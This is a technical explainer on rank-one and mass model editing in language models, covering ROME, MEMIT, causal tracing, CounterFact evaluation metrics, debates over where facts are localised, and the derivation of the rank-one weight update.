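# Limits of rank-one and mass model editing for facts and for a model's knowledge of itself

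## Facts, edits and how an edit is scored

Knowledge editing, or model editing, changes what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact without retraining the model and, ideally, without affecting anything else. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists its main uses as keeping a model up to date, removing sensitive information and fixing individual mistakes.

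The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by altering one matrix of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters and are very small by current standards. MEMIT and other successors edit many facts at once. Researchers built these methods for facts about the outside world, such as where a tower stands. It is much less clear whether they can change what a model outputs about its own name, maker or personality.

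### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers call it the feed-forward layer). Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

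$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The paper describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

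Attention moves information between tokens, but only from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP processes each position separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model predicts the next word from the vector at "of". That vector can lead to "Seattle" only if attention has brought it information about the Space Needle from the tokens in its name. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

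### The MLP as a store of keys and values

An MLP block consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. The first matrix maps the incoming vector to a larger one, typically with four times as many entries. The function shrinks some of these entries or sets them to zero, and the second matrix maps the result back to the original size. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but for some years few people studied what they do.

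Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that each of the thousands of units in the middle of the block is a small memory. It has a key, which measures how well the input matches some pattern, and a value, which the block adds to its output in proportion to the match. For instance, a key that responds to phrases that describe a period of time and end in "a" might pair with a value that favours "while" as the next word.

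They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 text openings that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, and in the upper layers they were more often about meaning. The evidence on values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the word that followed the key's most strongly activating text opening in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a clean lookup table would give, and in the lower layers the match was close to zero. The output also usually depends on more than one memory. A typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of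 examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

ROME and its successors are based on a variant of this idea. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) distinguish the per-neuron reading of Geva and colleagues from the per-layer reading of Meng and colleagues. In the per-layer reading, the key is the entire vector that enters the second matrix, and the value is the entire output vector. These keys and values are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention. The matrix $W$ looks up values by multiplication. For a set of keys $K$ and values $V$, training has found a $W$ such that $WK \approx V$. If the key at the name "Space Needle" produces a value that leads later layers to "Seattle", an editor could in principle adjust $W$ so that the same key produces a value that leads to "Rome".

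Describing the matrix this way doesn't establish that facts are stored in it. Even a sympathetic recent paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), presents the knowledge-retrieval picture as "one interpretation" of the layer. Researchers have tried to settle the question with causal tracing, in which they damage the input and restore internal states one at a time.

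### One fact and its test record

Model-editing researchers write a fact, or factual association, as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). To test whether a model has the association, they prompt it with the subject and relation and check whether it continues with the object. An edit is meant to change the object, for example from Seattle to Rome.

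The triple has a direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are separate associations for ROME, so changing both takes two edits.

They built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, to score such edits. Each record pairs a true triple with a false object of the right type, sampled from objects that appear with the same relation elsewhere in the data. They chose false objects because the model initially assigns them a low probability, so a high probability afterwards must come from the edit. The record printed in full in the paper changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. The table below shows a record constructed on the same pattern for the Space Needle.

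| Part of the record | Example | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edited prompt | "The Space Needle is in the city of" | "Rome" more probable than "Seattle" |
| Paraphrases (two) | "The Space Needle is located in" | "Rome" more probable than "Seattle" |
| Neighbouring subjects (ten prompts) | "Pike Place Market is in the city of" | "Seattle" more probable than "Rome" |
| Free text | "The Space Needle is surrounded by restaurants including" | Wording close to that of articles about things in Rome |

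The neighbours are other subjects for which the old object is true, here other places in Seattle. Meng and colleagues chose them because the neighbours' internal vectors probably lie close to the edited subject's, so an imprecise edit would affect them first.

### What the scores measure

Efficacy is the share of records in which, on the edited prompt itself, the new object has become more probable than the old one. Suppose that after the edit the model gives "Rome" a probability of 3%, "Seattle" 2% and "the" 40%. The record passes, although the model would most likely write neither city. Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the two probabilities, which would expose a case like this. Even the unedited GPT-2 XL passes 22.2% of the records, because it already ranks the false object above the true one. *MetaKE* (2026) still scores CounterFact by the same comparison. An older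 test set, zsRE, is stricter and requires the new answer to be the model's top choice.

Paraphrase generalisation is the same measurement on the reworded prompts. It is meant to catch an edit that has only taught the model to complete one sentence. However, both paraphrases keep the subject's name, which makes the test lenient for methods that attach the change to the key at that name. For example, "The Space Needle is located in" tests only a new wording of the relation. A prompt using "the tower built for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair" would test whether the change still applies when the building is described without its name, but the standard record includes no prompt of this kind.

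Specificity is the share of neighbour prompts on which the model still rates the old object as more likely than the new one. It can be very low even when the other two scores are high. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J by simply training it on the new fact, efficacy was 100% and paraphrase success 96.6%, but specificity fell from 83.0% to 10.3%. In the example, this would mean that the model rated Rome as more likely than Seattle on most neighbour prompts.

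The measured damage from an edit depends on which other facts the test includes. The zsRE set pairs each edit with a random, unrelated question. For example, an edit about when a Swiss tank entered service is paired with a question about an Australian labour strike. Plain training of GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on these unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but the same approach lowered specificity on CounterFact's neighbours from 78.1% to 40.4%.

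The neighbours are all *other* subjects, so they don't test whether an edit has changed other facts about the same subject, such as the Space Needle's height or architect. Meng and colleagues noticed this kind of error when they read the generated text. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this essence drift and concede that it's hard to detect quantitatively.

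Free text should be the harder test, because the model has to use the new fact without being asked about it directly. The usual consistency score compares word frequencies in the model's text with those in Wikipedia articles about subjects that share the new object, giving more weight to rare words. If an edit moves a landmark to Rome, text with Roman vocabulary therefore scores well whether or not its sentences make sense. A second score drops when the text becomes repetitive. Meng and colleagues also had 15 volunteers compare texts. The volunteers found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent than those from a constrained form of training, a difference the automatic scores had missed.

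Some evaluations use a shortcut called teacher forcing instead of letting the model write freely, even when the answer is several tokens long. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester feeds in the question together with the correct answer and checks, token by token, what the model would have predicted. A model that gets the first token wrong still receives the right one before predicting the second, which doesn't happen in real use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two procedures and found that every editing method did worse when the model had to continue from its own output, and that the weaker methods dropped the most.

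Papers use different terms for these properties, and sometimes the same term for different things. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) calls the three properties reliability, generality and locality. Its locality condition requires answers to stay the same as before the edit, not just the old object to score higher than the new one. Benz and colleagues use "locality" to mean that the edit changes few parameters.

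### Finetuning, adapters and chat templates

The main alternative to an edit is finetuning, which trains the model further on new examples. It takes many small steps, each adjusting the weights to make the desired text more probable. Full finetuning can change every weight in the model, whereas the plain training in the comparisons above was finetuning applied to only one layer and one fact.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains an addition to each chosen matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses thin matrices of width (or rank) 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical side length for the full matrix. For a square matrix of that size, low-rank adaptation trains 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million for full finetuning.

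A chat template is the fixed format that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Developers finetune assistant models on text in this format. CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences with no template, so success on them doesn't show that an edit also works when a user asks "Where is the Space Needle?" inside a template.

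### Which other statements should change

The standard scores check that an edit changes the model's answers to rewordings of the fact and leaves its answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Most of what a person would infer from the new fact falls into neither group. If the Space Needle is in Rome, it is in Italy, and visitors presumably pay in euros, but it is unclear whether the 1962 World's Fair was also in Rome or the tower was moved there later. Later benchmarks such as MQuAKE and RippleEdits do score such consequences, known as ripple effects, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. They can only score consequences for which someone can write down the right answer.

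Hase and colleagues argue that often nobody can say which other beliefs should change after an edit. For example, if Obama and Trudeau turn out to be compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing among these possible worlds. Asking people doesn't solve the problem. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, it should revise the probability that the species is venomous, but experts will disagree about how much, and a majority vote among annotators misrepresents their views if they split into two camps.

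An edit also comes without a source, evidence or surrounding conversation. Hase and colleagues give the example of a request that places the Space Needle in London. A person who heard this would want to know who was claiming it, and might well refuse to believe it. Editing tests don't distinguish between updates a model should accept and ones it should resist, and most only measure how well a method replaces truths with falsehoods. Such tests reveal little about correcting a model's mistakes, which Hase and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe as harder.

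It is also unclear whether the editor or the model is responsible for keeping the model's facts consistent after an edit. Hase and colleagues reason that if a model is a kind of database, the people who maintain it are responsible for its contradictions, so an editor who changes the Space Needle's location also has to change every fact that depends on it. If training has given the model something like beliefs of its own, one could expect it to work out the consequences itself, although ordinary training doesn't teach it to revise beliefs after a small change to its weights.

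In practice, the people who write the benchmark decide which answers count as correct after an edit. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) includes explicit instructions for the language model that grades the answers to treat the reference answers as authoritative and not to dispute them using real-world knowledge. Hase and colleagues tried to give the decision a firmer basis by training a small model from scratch on an artificial world in which, for example, a person's place of education makes certain occupations more likely. A statistical model of that world can then calculate how far each related probability should move after an edit, but nobody has such a calculation for an edit that puts the Space Needle in Rome.

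## Whether a fact has a location in the network

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which damages the input and restores internal states, to decide where ROME should edit the network. MEMIT builds on that choice.

### Three runs of one prompt

The experimenter first runs the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". This clean run gives a probability for "Seattle", and the software saves every state, meaning the vector for each token after each layer.

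The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The noise is about three times the normal spread of such vectors, so the model loses most of its information about which building the prompt is about. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" drops from 92.3% to 0.1%.

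The restoration run starts from the same noisy input. At one token and one layer, the software overwrites the damaged vector with the one it saved from the clean run, and the remaining layers carry on from there. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, the restored vector must have contained something the answer depends on. Two differences summarise the result, where $o$ is the correct object:

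$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Suppose restoring one vector raised the probability of "Seattle" to 40%. Its indirect effect would be 39.9 percentage points, out of a total effect of 92.2. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of where the answer can be recovered.

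### The peak at the subject's last token

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right object from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring single vectors had strong effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first effect is unsurprising because the model's prediction is computed from the last token's final vector. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 percentage points, a little under half of what the noise had removed.

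They then restored the contributions of the MLP and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single block did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, ten MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and ten attention blocks only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs contribute to the answer or merely sit near a vector that already contains it. They restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding all the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in the higher layers helped nearly as much as before. The MLPs in between must therefore add something needed for the answer. Holding the attention blocks at their corrupted values did not have this effect.

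The mechanism proposed from this evidence is that middle-layer MLPs respond to the subject's name by producing properties of the subject, these properties add up in the residual stream, and attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Traces of GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX showed a similar pattern, though the peak fell at different layers.

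### From the trace to the edit

The case for editing these MLPs can be written as three claims:

1. Restoring the state at the subject's last token recovers the fact.
2. So the MLP weights that produce this state store the fact.
3. So those weights are the right ones to edit.

Restoring the state recovers the fact only partly, and only on average. Meng and colleagues report exceptions. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", the first word of the name, and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi". The result also requires fairly strong noise, because weak noise leaves the answer mostly intact, with little to restore.

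Inferring storage from recovery is harder to defend, because tracing changes temporary vectors, while storage is a claim about weights. Restoring a clean vector brings back everything the model has computed about the subject so far, including which subject it is. The test with the frozen MLPs shows that these blocks contribute, but the effect appears only when ten of them are restored together, so the test cannot assign a fact to one matrix.

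Meng and colleagues also took the success of ROME edits as confirmation that facts are stored in the MLPs that tracing had identified. They tried edits at many combinations of token and layer in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and success on paraphrases peaked at layer 18, within the range identified by tracing.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this kind of inference on truthfulness instead of individual facts. Earlier work had selected 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) in Alpaca-7B because a simple classifier could use their outputs to tell true answers from false ones. Shifting these outputs in a "truthful" direction made the model's answers more truthful, and the same shift at randomly chosen heads had much less effect. This looks like good evidence that the 16 heads are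 special.

Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. At the 16 selected heads, it worked about as well as an edit trained without restriction to particular heads, but it often worked just as well at random heads. Next, they tested 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time and found five that each sufficed alone. None of the five had stood out in the classifier's results. The original contrast arose because they had used a crude edit that happened to suit the selected heads.

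This result concerns attention heads and a broad behaviour, so it doesn't refute the claim about MLPs and facts. But it does mean a successful ROME edit is weak evidence that the edited matrix already held the fact. The comparison across layers and tokens is better evidence than a single success, but it averages over many facts.

### Does the trace predict where an edit works?

If a fact should be edited where tracing finds it, then a layer with a strong trace for a given fact should be a good layer for editing that fact. Hase and colleagues checked this fact by fact. (This is an earlier paper than the one on the problems of model editing, with the same first author.)

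They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each one they computed the tracing effect at every layer, restoring five MLP layers at a time and taking the strongest effect at any token. They then edited the fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. Their measure of success was how far the edit raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise:

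$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{new}}) - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{new}})}$$

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict edit success. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation on its own, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

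Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and failures at layer 28 probably account for much of the 94.7%. The paper's wider comparison, in which edit success varied more, provides better evidence. It covered four methods (ROME, MEMIT, and constrained finetuning of either one layer or five) and five editing tasks, designed to make editing progressively more like tracing. The table shows the tasks for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

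| Task | What the edit tries to do |
| --- | --- |
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more probable |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more probable while noise hides the subject |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much unexplained. Tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was most clearly positive when finetuning was used for fact forcing, a task of little practical use that has the same input and goal as tracing. Even then, always picking an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to pick the layer.

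Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the analysis with paraphrase and neighbour scores, with GPT-2 XL, with zsRE, with a localisation method that sets states to zero instead of restoring them, and on facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. However, both models are small, and all the prompts are short English statements about named entities. Hase and colleagues caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently, which would include what a model has learned about itself.

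### Why edits work in the "wrong" layer

In GPT-J, ROME and MEMIT usually edit within layers 4 to 9. Many of the 652 facts have their strongest traces elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 still change them. Hase and colleagues tentatively suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a large enough contribution from one layer could override what five or ten others have added.

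Meng and colleagues had already conjectured something close to this, that any fact could be stored equally well in any of the middle MLPs. They supported it with a study of BERT (an older transformer) in which exchanging layers changed the model's behaviour very little. Hase and colleagues, however, cite work in which rearranging layers badly damaged performance. They say this would make their own explanation surprising, and they leave the question open.

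A defender of tracing can reply that it shows where the model reads a fact, which needn't be the only place to change it. Tracing might correctly identify the layers that normally supply "Seattle", even if an edit elsewhere can outweigh them. Hase and colleagues largely agree. They think tracing and editing answer different questions, and still consider tracing informative about which states carry factual information.

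This reply seems right, but anyone who accepts it must drop the claim that tracing identifies the weights to edit. It also makes edits less useful for confirming a trace. If edits work in layers that don't normally supply the fact, a successful edit can't show which layers do.

Tracing was more useful for identifying which token to edit. On average, ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens, and Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of the MLPs there. They add that nobody had yet tested the choice of token fact by fact, as they did for layers. Editing MLPs has also worked better than editing attention. When Meng and colleagues edited attention in the late layers, the model merely repeated the new object.

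### Tracing the words for the relation

The original traces damage only the subject, so they can only show where information about the subject matters. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., AAAI 2025) damages the relation instead. In "Marco Reus is a citizen of", it leaves the footballer's name intact and adds noise to "is a citizen of".

Restoring MLP and attention outputs then had an effect mainly at the last token of the relation. In GPT-2 XL, the average effect across layers was 2.23 percentage points at that token and at most 0.06 at any other. Results were similar in GPT-J. In Llama-2 7B, the same token had the largest effect, but the average was only 0.06 points.

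The last token of the relation is usually also the last token of the prompt, where Meng and colleagues had already found strong effects, as one would expect. To study what builds up there, Liu and colleagues applied the unembedding to the vector at that token after each layer of GPT-2 XL and looked at the 50 top-ranked words. The share of words that fit the relation, such as countries for a prompt about citizenship, rose until about layer 36 and then levelled off. Switching off the MLPs reduced this share far more than switching off attention. They interpret this as the model gathering candidate answers to the kind of question being asked and then extracting the right one.

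They use this to explain why ROME causes errors like essence drift. After an edit that makes Marco Reus a British citizen, the model also gives British-related answers about his wife and other unrelated matters. A transformer of this type reads from left to right, so at the end of "Marco Reus" it hasn't yet processed "is a citizen of". An edit attached to the name therefore can't depend on which relation follows. (The same arrangement causes trouble when several edits concern one subject.)

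To measure the problem, they added other facts about the edited subject to CounterFact and checked how often the correct object remained more probable than the newly inserted one. The unedited models score 100% by construction. After ROME edits, the scores were 41.1% for GPT-2 XL, 48.5% for GPT-J and 53.6% for Llama-2. In GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable than the correct answer in more than half of cases, even though the questions were unrelated to the edit.

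Their alternative, RETS, edits a later MLP at the relation's last token. Editing there carries the opposite risk, that the edit might make everyone a British citizen, so RETS adds a constraint to keep the outputs for other subjects unchanged. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL, in percent.

| Measure | ROME | RETS | RETS without the constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
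| Paraphrases | 96.4 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| Same relation, other subjects | 76.0 | 68.6 | 35.1 |
| Same subject, other relations | 41.1 | 78.5 | 86.9 |

RETS protects the subject's other attributes much better than ROME, but it does worse on paraphrases, other subjects and the fluency of generated text. Its average across the four measures is close to ROME's, slightly higher in GPT-2 XL and slightly lower in GPT-J. A good score on the subject's other attributes doesn't by itself confirm the account of relations. Constrained finetuning reached 74.9% on that measure without targeting the relation, apparently because its edits carry over to little else; it scored only 47.8% on paraphrases. The argument from word order is more convincing because it follows from how the model processes text and doesn't depend on any trace.

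*Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2024), an earlier attempt at tracing relations, adds very little. Its modified edit scored 41.07% on paraphrases and ROME scored 40.71%, a difference of two items out of 560.

### Other architectures

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 facts in each of several newer models. Small GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar peak in early MLP layers. The peak was in early attention layers instead in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

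Their tests of this finding gave conflicting results. When they held the Qwen attention blocks at their corrupted values, the effect hardly fell, although it should have if those blocks were essential. They concluded that this procedure doesn't suppress attention enough, and instead set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. With that method, attention again appeared more important than the MLPs.

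*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found the opposite pattern, with the main early peak in the MLPs and a secondary contribution from early attention. Model size or details of the method may explain the difference. Meng and colleagues had also found a larger contribution from early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2, so the balance between attention and MLPs probably varies even among fairly similar transformers.

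The evidence is stronger for the position at the end of the subject's name. Mamba is a recurrent model with neither attention nor MLP blocks. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts in its 2.8-billion-parameter version. They swapped the subject for another, such as Michael Jordan for Pelé, rather than adding noise, which can put a model into states it would never normally reach. They found strong effects at the subject's last token in early-to-middle layers and at the end of the prompt in later ones. In comparable transformers, MLPs are active only at the subject, but no component of Mamba was. ROME still worked on each of three matrices over a range of layers, and worked best on the matrix that produces the block's output.

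Sen Sharma and colleagues suspect that reading from left to right causes the pattern, because the end of the name is the first point at which a model can recognise the whole subject. Park and Jo's results count against this as a full explanation. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer of blank tokens and fills them in over several steps, reading the text in both directions. LLaDA, a model of this kind trained from scratch, still had its early peak in MLPs at the subject's last token. So did Dream, though its initial weights came from Qwen. The peaks were weaker and more spread out than in the matched ordinary models, even for facts that both models predicted with similar confidence.

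Edits to the diffusion models also worked best at the subject's last token when the new object was a single token. With longer objects, success fell much more sharply than in ordinary models, because the edit had been calculated for a blank answer rather than the partly filled ones that occur during generation. Including partly filled answers in the calculation recovered much of the loss. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the layers identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits.

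## How a rank-one edit rewrites one fact

ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP block so that the key at the end of the subject's name produces a new value. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues edit layer 18, near the middle of the range that causal tracing identified. They compute a key for the subject and a value for the new object, then solve for the matrix change that maps the key to the value while disturbing the matrix's other outputs as little as possible. The edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

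### The key

To move the Space Needle to Rome, the software runs the model on text that ends in "Space Needle" and records the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the name. This vector varies with the words before the name, because attention has already mixed some of their information into it. Meng and colleagues therefore average over several texts with random openings $x_j$, where $s$ is the subject:

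$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The model generates the openings itself. The tested version used ten openings of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens. Averaging over them raised GPT-2 XL's overall CounterFact score from 86.1 to 89.2. This score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase success and specificity, so one bad result lowers it sharply. Using longer openings or more of them made almost no difference.

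The key does not depend on the words after the name, so "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle is located in" produce the same key.

### The value

The value $v_*$ is an output vector that would lead the rest of the model to "Rome". No formula gives it directly, because many layers lie between the edited block and the prediction. Instead, the software treats the block's output at the end of the name as a free vector $z$ and adjusts it by gradient descent, with all the model's weights fixed. It minimises

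$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P$ gives the unedited model's probabilities and $P_z$ gives them with $z$ substituted for the block's output. The first term falls as the new object $o_*$ becomes more probable after the edited prompt $p$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes changes in what the model predicts the subject is. It compares the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" (the prompt $p'$) with and without the substitution, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the unedited model would continue with "tower", the penalty discourages a $z$ that makes it continue with "restaurant".

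*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) describes the penalty as a way to prevent unintended changes to related knowledge, but it covers the continuation of only one sentence. It may keep the model describing the Space Needle as a tower, but it does not cover the tower's height or architect. This is consistent with the damage Liu and colleagues measured in other facts about an edited subject.

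The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss falls to 0.05. If all of that loss came from the first term, the probability of "Rome" would be about 95%. So the method looks for a value that gives "Rome" a probability close to 1, which is much higher than the efficacy score requires.

### Solving for the new weights

The matrix $W$ now has to return $v_*$ for $k_*$ while its outputs for other keys stay as close as possible to what they were. Let the columns of $K$ be keys from ordinary text and the columns of $V$ the outputs that belong to them. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ should

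$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

This is a least-squares problem with one exact condition. The standard way to solve it is with a Lagrange multiplier, here an unknown vector $\Lambda$ that enforces the condition. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{W}KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Meng and colleagues assume that the original matrix was already the best fit for these keys and values, so that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. They subtract this from the line above and write $C$ for $KK^\top$:

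$$(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{W} - W = \Lambda k_*^\top C^{-1}$$

The condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the change to the weights is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\;k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The vector $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the desired output and the matrix's current output. $C$ is the uncentred covariance of keys in ordinary text, which records how strongly each entry of a key tends to be active and which entries are active together. Meng and colleagues estimated it once per model from 100,000 keys, taken at every token of randomly sampled Wikipedia articles. Multiplying $C$ by a constant does not change the edit, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator.

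The formula is valid whether or not the matrix stores facts. If $V$ is the set of outputs $W$ currently gives, the assumption that $W$ is the best fit holds automatically, and the procedure minimises the change in the layer's output on ordinary text.

$\Delta$ has rank one because it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also writes it. Its rows are all multiples of $k_*^\top C^{-1}$, and its columns are all multiples of $v_* - Wk_*$. For each incoming key, the edit adds a multiple of $v_* - Wk_*$ to the output, in proportion to how well the key matches $k_*^\top C^{-1}$. This row vector depends only on the subject's key and $C$. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) use this to identify the edited subject by comparing the weights before and after the edit.

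### How much of the edit reaches other keys

Since the edit responds to a pattern and not to a name, it affects other text too. For any other key $k'$, the output moves by

$$\Delta k' = (v_* - Wk_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The edit moves each key's output by some fraction of the vector that turns "Seattle" into "Rome" for the Space Needle. The fraction is 1 for the edited key, so for any other key it gives the share of the edit that key receives.

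Suppose keys had just two entries, with $k_* = (1, 1)$ and

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

The 4 means that the second entry is strongly active in ordinary text. The inverse of $C$ has 1 and 1/4 on its diagonal, so $k_*^\top C^{-1} = (1,\ 0.25)$ and the denominator is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. For another key $k' = (0, 1)$, the numerator is 0.25 and the share is $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix, which ignores the statistics of ordinary text, would make the numerator 1, the denominator 2 and the share 0.5.

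Using $C$ increases the leak for some keys, such as $(1, 0)$, where the share rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The edit now relies mainly on the first entry, which ordinary text uses less, so it affects fewer other texts but has a stronger effect on those it does reach.

On average this is a good trade. If $C$ holds averages instead of sums, the mean of the squared share over ordinary text works out as

$$\text{mean of (share)}^2 = \frac{1}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

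In the example this is 0.8, compared with 1.25 for the edit that uses the identity matrix. A clean edit therefore needs a key unlike those of other text, so that $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ is large. When a subject's key consists of patterns common across text, even the best rank-one edit will affect other text.

However, the average covers all of Wikipedia, most of which has nothing to do with landmarks. Pike Place Market can still receive a large share of an edit to a fact about the Space Needle, even when the average is tiny.

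### The original results

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, restoring the model after each edit. They compared it with finetuning of one layer, with a version of that finetuning that limits how far each weight can move, and with MEND, which trains a separate network to predict weight changes. The table gives percentages, except for the overall score.

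| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Finetuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained finetuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
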